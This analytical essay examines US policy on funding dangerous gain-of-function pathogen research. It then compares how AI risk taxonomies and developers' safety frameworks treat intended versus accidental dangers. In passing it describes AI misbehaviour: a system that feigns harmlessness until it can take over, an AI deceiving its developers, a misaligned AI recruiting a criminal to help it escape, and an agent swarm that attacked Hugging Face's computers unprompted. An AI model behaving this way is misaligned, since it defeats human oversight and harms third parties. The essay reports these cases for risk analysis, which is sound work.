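The 2024 policy barely took effect. The day before its start date of 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. According to NIH's *Implementation Update*, the agency stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told scientists to search their current projects for it. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension,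 or Termination* (2025) relayed the definition to its staff as research on an infectious agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The order covered such research if it sought or achieved one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society. It did not cover outcomes that researchers should expect but have neither sought nor produced.

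The replacement came more than ten months late and restored the missing part.

| Policy | Agents covered | What brings research under the policy | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents | It produces a listed effect, aims to, or could reasonably be expected to | Review |
| 2017 | Potential pandemic pathogens | Experts could reasonably expect it to create, transfer or use an enhanced one | Review by a department panel |
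| 2024 | A longer list, plus other pathogens that might gain pandemic potential | Experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood" | Two levels of review |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | It seeks or achieves a listed outcome | Suspension or loss of funding |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome | No federal funding |

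### Seeking, achieving and risking a dangerous result

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. Apart from small changes in wording, the outcomes are close to those of 2012:

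- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The word "seeks" creates a test of purpose, which applies to the immediate aim. A team that wants to make a flu virus more contagious can't get federal money for it by explaining that it hopes to prevent a pandemic. The test is easy to apply before work begins, because scientists state their aims when they ask for money, but a team could easily evade it by describing the same experiments as a study of which mutations affect transmission.

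A test of purpose alone would rank projects badly. Suppose one team tries to make a virus more contagious by a method with a 0.1% chance of success, while another has a different aim but a 5% chance of making the same virus by accident. If the two laboratories are equally secure, the second project is 50 times as dangerous, even though only the first team seeks the outcome. Aims still matter because the first team might keep trying until it succeeded, but it would need about 50 attempts to reach a similar chance.

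The third limb, "substantial risk", is meant to cover teams like the second. It doesn't depend on what the researchers want, and apparently not on what they believe either, so it is stricter than recklessness in criminal law, which requires awareness of the risk. But the policy doesn't define "substantial". The second team's project would pass this limb if the threshold were 10%, but the government couldn't fund it if the threshold were 1%.

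As with the sixty laboratory directors, the answer also depends on how the work is grouped. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 unrelated changes makes a virus spread much more easily, and that the changes are independent. For a project that tries *n* changes,

chance of at least one dangerous result = 1 − 0.999^*n*

A project that tries 1,000 changes has a 63% chance, which is substantial on any reading. If the university divides the same work into 20 grants of 50 changes each, every grant has a chance of just under 5%, but the total risk is the same. Reviewers could prevent this by assessing a laboratory's whole programme, but under the policy, scientists must evaluate each research proposal.

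"Achieves" is an effect test. It can't help anyone decide whether to fund an experiment, because there is no result yet, but it works as a rule for stopping. When researchers get a listed outcome that nobody wanted or expected, the work becomes ineligible for federal money from then on if the possible consequences are serious enough.

Together, the three limbs give origin very little influence on whether the government will pay. The contagious virus is ineligible whether a team aimed to make it, was likely to make it by accident, or made it unexpectedly. Origin does change the timing, since a stated aim or a substantial risk stops the project before it starts, while an unexpected result stops it afterwards. This seems about right for accidents, because the intent behind a virus doesn't affect how fast it spreads if it escapes.

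The policy still treats engineered viruses differently from natural ones. A scientist may collect a deadly virus from a bat and keep it in the same freezer as an engineered one without seeking any of the seven outcomes. The difference may be reasonable, because the natural virus already exists outside the laboratory. But bringing it into a city could expose people there, and the policy leaves that risk to other safety rules.

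### Potential cases and the weighing of benefits

Separate rules cover "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that "could potentially result in" a listed outcome with significant consequences. The government may fund this work only after an independent panel confirms that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind. Before the review, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at her institution write an assessment of the risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risks. The panel should normally answer within 90 days.

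The definition of "has the potential" here is almost word for word the 2024 policy's definition of "reasonably anticipated". If that is the standard for the separate track, a project goes to the panel when an outcome has a non-trivial likelihood and loses its funding when the likelihood is substantial. The important boundary is then between "non-trivial" and "substantial", but the policy gives no number or example to show where it lies.

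The track also shifts the burden of proof to the institution. Under the older rules, reviewers could approve an experiment they expected to produce a dangerous pathogen if its benefits were large enough. Now the institution has to show how it will change the experiment so that no such pathogen results. The policy also requires that the plan for reducing risks not be a plan for carrying out "potential" research, which is odd because the panel exists to let some of that research proceed.

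The condition about consequences matters because the definition of a biological agent is very broad. It covers microbes that can harm any living organism, spoil food or damage equipment. Without the condition, changing which plants a mild fungus infects would count as dangerous research. The policy's examples of significant consequences include an uncontrolled outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function, and trade losses for an important farm product. Harmful information can also count.

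The research only has to be such that it "could" have these consequences, however unlikely they are. An estimate of expected harm would multiply the chances. Suppose that one project has a 60% chance of creating a crop disease that would cost farmers $500 million if it escaped, and another has a 2% chance of creating a flu virus that would kill a million people. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping once it exists, the expected losses are

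crop disease: 0.6 × 0.001 × $500 million = $300,000

flu virus: 0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 20 deaths

Almost everyone would worry more about the flu project. But under the policy, the crop project clearly has a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome and may lose its funding, while the flu project might qualify for the separate track. A rule with fixed thresholds can't rank hazards as a priority list does, though a good panel could do some of the ranking case by case.

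A footnote to the policy's definition of banned research says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that this benefit should be weighed against the possible negative consequences. A project that deliberately makes a virus more contagious might therefore escape the ban if its contribution to a vaccine is valuable enough, but elsewhere the policy says that such research should not receive support. Officials could read the footnote as an exception for vaccine work or as a reminder that the ban gives up some medical benefits.

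If a project's expected benefits can exempt it from being classified as dangerous, two reviewers who agree on every probability can still classify it differently because one places more value on a vaccine it might produce. The legal definition of recklessness also depends on whether a risk was justified. Weighing the benefits is sensible, but reviewers' decisions would be easier to check if they first decided whether the research was dangerous and then, separately, whether its benefits justified the danger.

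### Mirror organisms and computer designs

Another footnote counts the creation of mirror organisms, such as mirror bacteria, as making an agent more harmful. Without this footnote, someone could claim that building a mirror bacterium enhances nothing, because it would be a new organism.

The ban covers only federal funding and doesn't make the work illegal. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science, reports that no government has yet prohibited mirror-life research by law and that some scientists consider a ban premature. The funding ban holds back little research for now, since the researchers who wanted to build mirror bacteria had already stopped. Its value depends on whether it still deters people in ten or twenty years, when the work may be easier.

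The footnote doesn't mention the mirror ribosome, the component that scientists disagree about. A ribosome isn't an organism, so making one is not obviously covered. An agency could argue that a project to build one has a substantial risk of leading to a mirror bacterium, but that argument seems weak for a single grant when the bacterium may be decades away. The separate track for potential cases seems to fit better.

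The policy treats designing an organism on a computer differently from making it. Scientists may use software, including AI, to design new biological agents without losing federal money, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent based on such a design, the ordinary test applies.

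There is a good case for drawing the line at laboratory work. A design can't infect anyone, most computer models in biology have nothing to do with weapons, and laboratory work is easier to inspect than code. But the design may be the hard part. If a funded scientist publishes a design for a dangerous virus, somebody with no federal grant could build it, and information can be hazardous under the policy's own definition of significant consequences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that under the policy, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are combining. Monitoring is much weaker than the limits on laboratory work.

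### When an experiment goes wrong

Scientists with federal money must keep checking whether their research has become dangerous as the policy defines it. If it may meet the definition of banned research, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists who fail "to recognize and report unanticipated" dangerous research can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Institutions can face penalties too.

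The rule would probably have applied to the mousepox experiment if an American agency had paid for it. The virus killed vaccinated mice, so the experiment produced one of the listed outcomes, making a vaccine less effective, although nobody sought this result and experts might have thought it unlikely. The virus itself was no danger to people, so the experiment could have met the condition about consequences only through the risk that others would copy the method. The scientists would have had one day to decide whether the rule applied.

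Penalizing scientists for hiding an unexpected result, but not for getting one, gives them a reason to report it. The EcoHealth dispute suggests why this matters, since a funder can do little about a result it hears about months later. The duty to recognize a dangerous result also discourages wilful blindness.

The same duty may be unfair to scientists who look carefully and still miss something. An early result often turns out to be a contaminated sample or a statistical fluke, and reasonable experts may disagree for weeks about what it means. Under the policy, penalties "may" follow, so agencies can excuse honest mistakes. A cautious scientist who can't count on being excused might report every odd result or choose a safer subject. Choosing a safer subject reduces the danger from surprises but gives up whatever the research would have discovered.

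Enforcement otherwise relies largely on paperwork. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the independent panel may audit up to 25% of the proposals for which they answered no. If auditors checked a random quarter of these and always recognized a wrong answer, a scientist who wrongly answered no once a year for five years would have a 76% chance of being caught (1 − 0.75^5). If they checked half as many, the chance would be 49%.

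### Critics and the government's reply

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter controls, but he is less happy with this policy than with the 2024 one. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest of the same Science article, quotes him as saying that the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Because the terms are undefined, a lenient official could decide that almost nothing has a substantial risk, and a strict one could refuse any project that might conceivably change a pathogen.

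Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects more strongly. She thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. Huxiu (虎嗅网) also reports her point that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results. This is a serious problem for the "substantial risk" test, since nobody has good statistics on how often experiments accidentally make pathogens more dangerous. It is less of a problem for the "seeks" test, because scientists know what they are trying to do.

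The 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 give some support to the fear of overreach. About half involved tuberculosis, which experts don't usually expect to cause a sudden, dangerous epidemic because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, without using the viruses themselves. These pauses happened under the executive order, before the 2026 policy existed, and a temporary pause may reasonably be broader than a permanent ban. But the order used much the same list of outcomes as the policy, so the pauses show how broadly officials can read that list when they have no guidance on its limits.

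The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, supports oversight but says that shutting down the categories of research the policy describes would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (ASM 2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent or treat illness.

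Whether Segal is right depends on how much safer the facilities would be. The earlier virus project's research was worth $40 million after costs, and its expected harm was $60 million. If spending $3 million on extra containment cut the expected harm by 90%, to $6 million, the project would have a net benefit of $31 million and be worth continuing. If the containment cut the harm by only a third, to $40 million, the project would have a net loss of $3 million and should still stop. Critics and supporters of the ban could both accept this arithmetic, but they lack a reliable figure for how often well-run laboratories leak.

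The government answers that the older rules were the confusing ones. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), says the policy combines several "complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". It adds that the policy isn't intended to impede basic or applied research and doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work.

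Bhattacharya's point is a good one, because an independent panel that publishes its members' names and reports every year addresses the complaint that funders were judging research they wanted to support. It also provides some of the openness that Lipsitch found lacking in 2024. The claim about clarity is less convincing. A single standard is easier to find than four overlapping ones, but scientists still have to guess what "substantial" means, and the document gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one place and 120 days in another.

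The ban also covers only part of the research. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report its privately funded work of this kind each year but doesn't have to stop it. Organizations with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. Some of the banned work could therefore move to private sponsors, which would weaken the ban.

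Guidance from the agencies could settle many of these arguments. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, restated the test without explaining its terms and kept the suspended projects on hold until NIH issued detailed requirements. NIH promised guidance within 120 days, a deadline that fell in November. A draft biosafety policy, which NIH released for comment in August, would extend its laboratory safety rules to all biohazards. An NIH notice of 13 November, listed in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, will require federally funded scientists from 13 July 2027 to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. That requirement partly covers the gap between a computer design and a living virus, because anyone building the virus, for whatever purpose, usually has to order its genetic material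 first.

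## How classifications of AI risk record intent

The American rules for pathogen research end up treating a danger that scientists seek much like one they find by accident. Researchers who classify AI risks often begin by separating deliberate dangers from accidental ones, but they differ over whose intentions to record and at what stage. The same AI system can therefore be listed as a deliberate danger in one classification and a malfunction in another.

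### Eight pathways to dangerous AI

Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts dangerous AI systems by the cause of the danger and by whether it arose before or after deployment (release for use). Four causes and two stages give eight pathways.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Developers build a cyber weapon, or an insider sabotages a safe project | A hacker or user turns a safe system to crime |
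| By mistake | Developers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a command |
| Environment | The software comes complete from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A superhuman system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

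The "on purpose" row combines origin and use. A cyber weapon is a deliberately developed hazard, but a safe system that a criminal takes over may have become dangerous only through its use. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most problems fit several categories. Surprisingly, his discussion of mistakes includes an imagined AI that Islamic State builds to enforce its religious law. The AI works exactly as designed, though Westerners might consider it malevolent. By the definition used here, it would be deliberately developed, because its makers wanted the property that others fear.

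Yampolskiy's main claim is that deliberate malevolent design is the most important problem in AI safety, although most work in the field concerned poor design. He argues that malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs an AI to be dangerous can include every other kind of flaw, such as bad goals, bugs and a drive to improve itself. Critics of AI safety research often say that the predicted dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. He thinks this criticism doesn't apply to malevolent design, because better engineering won't remove a danger that the engineers intend.

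The premise about including every other flaw concerns the worst case. If malicious designers can copy any mistake and add to it, the worst system they could build is at least as bad as the worst that anyone builds by mistake. But the premise doesn't help to estimate how often anyone builds such a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malevolent AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people, and a badly designed one has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1 million. The expected deaths per year are

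malevolent design: 0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000

design mistake: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The malevolent system has the worse outcome, but the mistake should rank higher if both are equally easy to prevent.

Even the claim about severity depends partly on probability. Any program that a malicious person could write might in principle also result from a mistake, so the worst possible program is the same in both cases. Malice makes an AI developer more likely to produce something terrible, but this is the argument from effort again, and effort doesn't guarantee success. The few organizations that can train the most capable models mostly want to sell a useful product, although a malicious group could make its task easier by starting from somebody else's model.

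Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, come closer to an argument about frequency. They list eleven kinds of people and organizations that might create malevolent AI, including armies, criminals, doomsday cults and psychopaths, and stress how numerous these groups could be. The list shows many possible motives, but estimating a rate would also require knowing how many of these groups try and how many succeed. It also includes people who ignore precautions because they deny that AI is risky. These people belong with the careless designers, since they don't want the AI to hurt anyone.

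### The MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 documents and classified them with a version of Yampolskiy's scheme that they revised over three rounds. They dropped "environment" as a separate cause, for example, because coders had used it only to show that nobody had acted. The final version records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Coders can choose "other" for each, which covers cases where the source document was unclear.

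This scheme classifies a risk as intentional if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the same wording. The definition covers both aiming at a harm and expecting it, which the *Model Penal Code* treats as separate states of mind. Terror Bomber, who wants the children to die, and Strategic Bomber, who only expects it, would both count as causing the deaths intentionally. The factory's poisonings would also count as intentional once the owners knew about them.

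The working definition of a deliberately developed hazard also includes knowledge, but it concerns what the makers know about the dangerous property. The repository's definition concerns the outcome. The virus researchers know that their virus is contagious but expect to contain it, so an escape would count as unintentional under the repository's definition even though the hazard was deliberate.

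The results suggest that the coders didn't always apply the definition literally. They followed how the original authors presented each risk and tried not to infer intentions. They marked 67% of environmental risks as unintentional and only 10% as intentional. Yet anyone who builds a data centre for AI expects it to use a lot of electricity, so that harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. For risks of inequality and worse jobs, they marked 35% as intentional and 22% as unintentional. Like environmental harms, these are often known side effects of making money from AI, so it is hard to see why the coders marked them as intentional so much more often.

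The intention can also belong to the AI. In the category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, 52% of the risks are intentional, and the sources describe the AI as the cause of nearly all of these. Humans intentionally cause only 1% of the risks in this category. In the category for AI with dangerous capabilities, 70% of the risks are intentional, again mostly on the AI's part. An ability that no developer planned can therefore count as intentional because the AI would use it to pursue a goal.

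### Why equal shares don't mean equal risks

Across the whole repository, 35% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded for cause are intentional, 35% are unintentional and 30% are "other". These shares count descriptions in documents. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so the equal shares don't show that deliberate and accidental dangers from AI are about equally serious.

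The number of database entries for a risk doesn't measure how much harm it would do. If ten frameworks mention AI-assisted fraud and one mentions a fault that could shut down a national power grid, fraud gets ten entries and the fault gets one. The count also depends on how finely each framework divides a risk, so one that splits fraud into five types adds five entries instead of one. Frameworks also overlap because some draw on others. Three of the 74 documents are related papers from 2021 to 2023 with the same lead author, so some of their risks are in the database several times.

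The coding is another source of error. One person coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. The codes also depend heavily on how an author phrased a risk, so even a difference of several percentage points between the shares of intentional and unintentional risks would mean little.

When the risks are broken down by cause and timing, the most common combination is humans intentionally causing harm after deployment, at 18%. Humans intentionally causing harm before deployment, which is roughly the problem Yampolskiy considers most important, makes up only 2%. These frameworks mention criminals who use AI far more often than people who build AI to do harm. A count of mentions can't show whether that emphasis is right or neglects a rare but terrible danger.

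Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI systems with technical standards. A regulator can use the repository as a checklist to see which kinds of risk its rules have missed, but not to decide how to divide a budget between the two sources of risk.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

In their approach for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk:

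- misuse: a user tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's intent;
- misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent;
- mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks: harm results from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security", a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It says that this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover every risk. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it escape, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

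One of the gaps is Yampolskiy's main concern, an AI that a group builds to attack people. If the AI obeys, nobody has acted against the developer's intent, so the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. The omission is understandable in a plan for a company's own models, since the company presumably doesn't intend to attack anyone. But if a government adopted the same four areas as its list of AI dangers, the list would have no obvious place for an AI built by a malicious developer.

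The word "knowingly" is also much broader here than in criminal law. An AI counts as knowing about a harm if the reason for it lies in the model or its training, even if the AI can't put that reason into words. Loan software that is biased against a minority is one example of misalignment. If an AI jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. The coders at MIT marked 78% of the risks of unfair discrimination as unintentional, so the same biased software could be classed as causing harm knowingly in one scheme and accidentally in the other.

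The distinction is still useful for choosing defences, which is its purpose. A developer can look for the source of the bias in the model and its training data, but could not discover the funeral by inspecting the model. However, the distinction is little help in identifying origin in the sense used here. Misalignment arises when training rewards the wrong behaviour, or when an AI learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training. For the developer, both are usually side effects, whatever the AI "knows" afterwards.

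Shah and colleagues rank the areas, though without numbers. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they judge that harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole is significantly less likely to come from mistakes. They reason that ordinary safety engineering already makes such disasters from human error very unlikely, and that defences that can stop an adversary should also stop most mistakes. They allow for two exceptions, military uses and research in which an AI develops a technology without realizing it is harmful. As an example of the second, an AI might have created mirror life if scientists had not already warned of the danger. They leave structural risks aside because a single developer can do little about them.

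These arguments are about probability and tractability, as they should be. Mistakes get a lower estimate because they involve no adversary, and nobody adds extra weight for malice. Shah and colleagues worry most about an AI that secretly pursues a long-term goal its developers didn't want. Yampolskiy puts malicious human designers first, so the two works disagree about whether the worst danger is one that people build on purpose.

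Reducing one kind of risk can increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods of aligning AI with human goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. One reason is that an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to cause harm. If a method averted 100 expected deaths from misalignment and added 30 from misuse, it would avert 70 overall, but an official responsible only for misalignment would credit it with 100. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some methods could in principle avoid the trade-off, and they recommend good governance and controls on what AI systems can do.

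### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues use three categories in the International AI Safety Report 2026: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the first as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm, and the second as AI failing or operating outside its intended parameters. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society, and include job losses and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a "systemic risk" in one document may not be one in the other.)

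The first category is about use, so the relevant intent is the user's, whether the developer trained the model to find software flaws or discovered the ability later. The second includes everyday errors and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. An AI deceiving its developers would therefore count as a malfunction here, while Shah and colleagues would treat the AI as an adversary.

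The report doesn't rank the three categories or recommend policies. It covers only risks that arise from the most advanced AI. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new one leaves these to other assessments, which isn't evidence that they matter less.

Four examples show how much the classifications differ.

| | Yampolskiy | Slattery and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
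|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group builds an AI for attacks and uses it | On purpose, before deployment | Human, intentional | No clear place | Malicious use |
| A fraudster uses an ordinary AI model | On purpose, after deployment | Human, intentional | Misuse | Malicious use |
| An AI learns to deceive its developer | By mistake or independently | Usually AI, intentional | Misalignment | Malfunction |
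| Developers all cut safety testing to keep up with rivals | No clear place | Usually human; intent disputed | Structural risk | A pressure that makes risks harder to manage |

The first two examples differ in origin. Yampolskiy's scheme and the repository's timing question separate them, while Bengio and colleagues put both under malicious use. Shah and colleagues' areas separate them only in that the first doesn't clearly fit any area. The difference could matter a great deal to a regulator, because banning an AI that is useful only for attacks would deprive the public of almost nothing, whereas banning an ordinary model would also take it away from everyone who uses it honestly.

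### Structural risks

The last example in the table is the kind that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had in mind in a 2019 essay, which objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm, where a person did something malicious or a system failed. The incentives that led to that step may be easier to change, but they go unnoticed. Dafoe later co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper, which gives structural risks their own area and cites the essay.

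Suppose five AI developers each test their models for six months. One cuts this to three months to release sooner, and the others follow because they would lose customers if they didn't. A year later, one model fails because of a flaw that longer testing would have caught. An investigator who has to choose between accident and misuse will call it an accident and recommend fixing the model. But the next failure may come from any of the five, and a developer that returns to six months alone may lose its customers to the others.

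Each developer in the race knows that less testing is dangerous, has deliberately made its own model riskier, and could stop doing so. But no single developer can end the race, just as no single driver can end city smog. By the working definition, the race is therefore a side-effect hazard, even though everyone in it understands what is happening. The coders at MIT were divided about competition between developers or states, marking 40% of those risks as intentional and 45% as unintentional.

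Giving extra weight to intended harm would move structural risks down a priority list, since nobody intends the harm they cause. Ranking risks by how often documents mention them could do the same. Slattery and colleagues found competitive pressures in 21% of the documents and risks from interactions among several AI systems in only 7%. Neither figure is a reason to think these risks are small. An individual company has a better reason to rank them lower, as Shah and colleagues do, because they are harder for it to address. That reason applies much less to governments, which can impose the same testing period on all five developers at once.

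### Intent in incident records

Records of past harms are better evidence of frequency than lists of possible harms. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three schemes that researchers have applied to its incidents. One describes the harm, and another describes the system's goal, technology and technical failure. The third, the MIT scheme, lets coders mark each incident as intentional, unintentional or other. *Whose Risks Count?* similarly separates intended use from misuse.

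The MIT scheme works better for incidents than for predictions in one way, because each entry is an event rather than an author's description of a possibility. But it still doesn't show whether a hazard was developed deliberately. If one person makes a fake nude image of a classmate with an app sold for that purpose, and another uses a general image editor, coders would probably mark both cases as human, intentional and after deployment. They would need another field, for what the developer was trying to build, to show how much of the harm comes from tools made to cause it.

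Incident counts also depend on what people notice and report. Fraud victims usually find out that money is missing, but someone denied a loan by biased software may never learn why. If that pattern is common, intentional harms will make up a larger share of recorded harms than of all harms. Incident counts also leave out disasters that have never happened, however likely they are.

For those dangers, the main alternative is to ask experts. Slattery and colleagues call for estimates of how likely and severe AI risks are, and cite a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament about existential risks as an example. The tournament had separate questions for engineered and natural pathogens but treated AI as a single source of danger. To test Yampolskiy's claim, a survey would have to divide AI in the same way, with separate estimates for systems that people build to do harm, ordinary systems that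 people misuse, and systems that cause harm nobody wanted.

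## AI developers' safety frameworks: abilities sought and abilities that emerge

Before each release, the companies that train the most capable AI models have to decide which abilities to test for and what to do if a model turns out to have them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for these decisions. All three frameworks start from what a model can do and how much damage could follow, and none treats a dangerous ability differently because the company trained for it.

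### How the companies choose what to guard against

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit criteria. Although version 2 dates from April 2025, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, and the company was still applying it in September. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

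- plausible: there is a causal pathway to severe harm, "enabled by frontier AI";
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm";
- severe: the harm could reach the level just described;
- net new: the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with older tools, such as those of 2021;
- "instantaneous or irremediable": people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

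OpenAI currently tracks model abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. None of its criteria for choosing these areas concerns how a model acquired an ability. The "net new" criterion comes closest because it concerns what AI adds to existing dangers, much as the American rule for H5N1 studies depended on whether a virus could have evolved naturally. But an ability can be net new whether or not anyone intended it.

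The criteria can exclude a danger from the list for reasons other than its size. OpenAI moved nuclear risks to a second list, of abilities that need more research, partly because it can't fully study weapons development without classified information. The fifth criterion may also make attacks more likely to be listed than slow side effects. A cyberattack does its damage quickly, whereas leaded petrol harmed people over decades and governments could end the harm with a ban. An AI hazard that worked like leaded petrol might fail the criterion even if it killed more people than a cyberattack.

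Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. The company sets critical levels for particular abilities and says the framework is designed to "address risks in proportion to their severity" (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, the latest version merges the risks from misalignment with those from automated AI research. The merged category therefore covers unwanted behaviour as well as an ability that developers seek. The analysis adds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

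Anthropic has changed its approach the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that the original policy defined levels of ability and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, describing it as a voluntary framework to "mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry, and risk reports with rules for external review.

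Thresholds for abilities are common across the industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organization METR, compares twelve companies' policies, including version 2 of OpenAI's and earlier versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. It describes the thresholds as points at which an ability would pose severe risk "and require new mitigations". In the terms used here, a threshold is an effect test, because a company has to act once its model has the ability, whether or not the company intended it.

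OpenAI tests any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, including minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and starts work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross one. Intent matters mainly when OpenAI chooses the safeguards, because it plans separately for a malicious user and for a misaligned model. These plans differ by how the harm would come about, regardless of what the developer aimed to build.

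### Hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. It withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software before attackers had anything similar.

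The ability was unplanned, but it may not have been emergent in the strict sense, like the earlier example of a model that learns to hack by learning to code. A year before, OpenAI had defined a threshold for models that find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. AI developers therefore expected the ability, even if they couldn't say which model would have it first.

Under the working definition, the hacking ability was a side effect if Anthropic didn't know about it during training. It became deliberate by knowledge when the company measured it and kept using the model. The danger didn't change then, and Anthropic said it restricted access because of how strong the ability was, so the classification made no practical difference.

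OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer. In July a swarm of its AI agents attacked computers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded to both events by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

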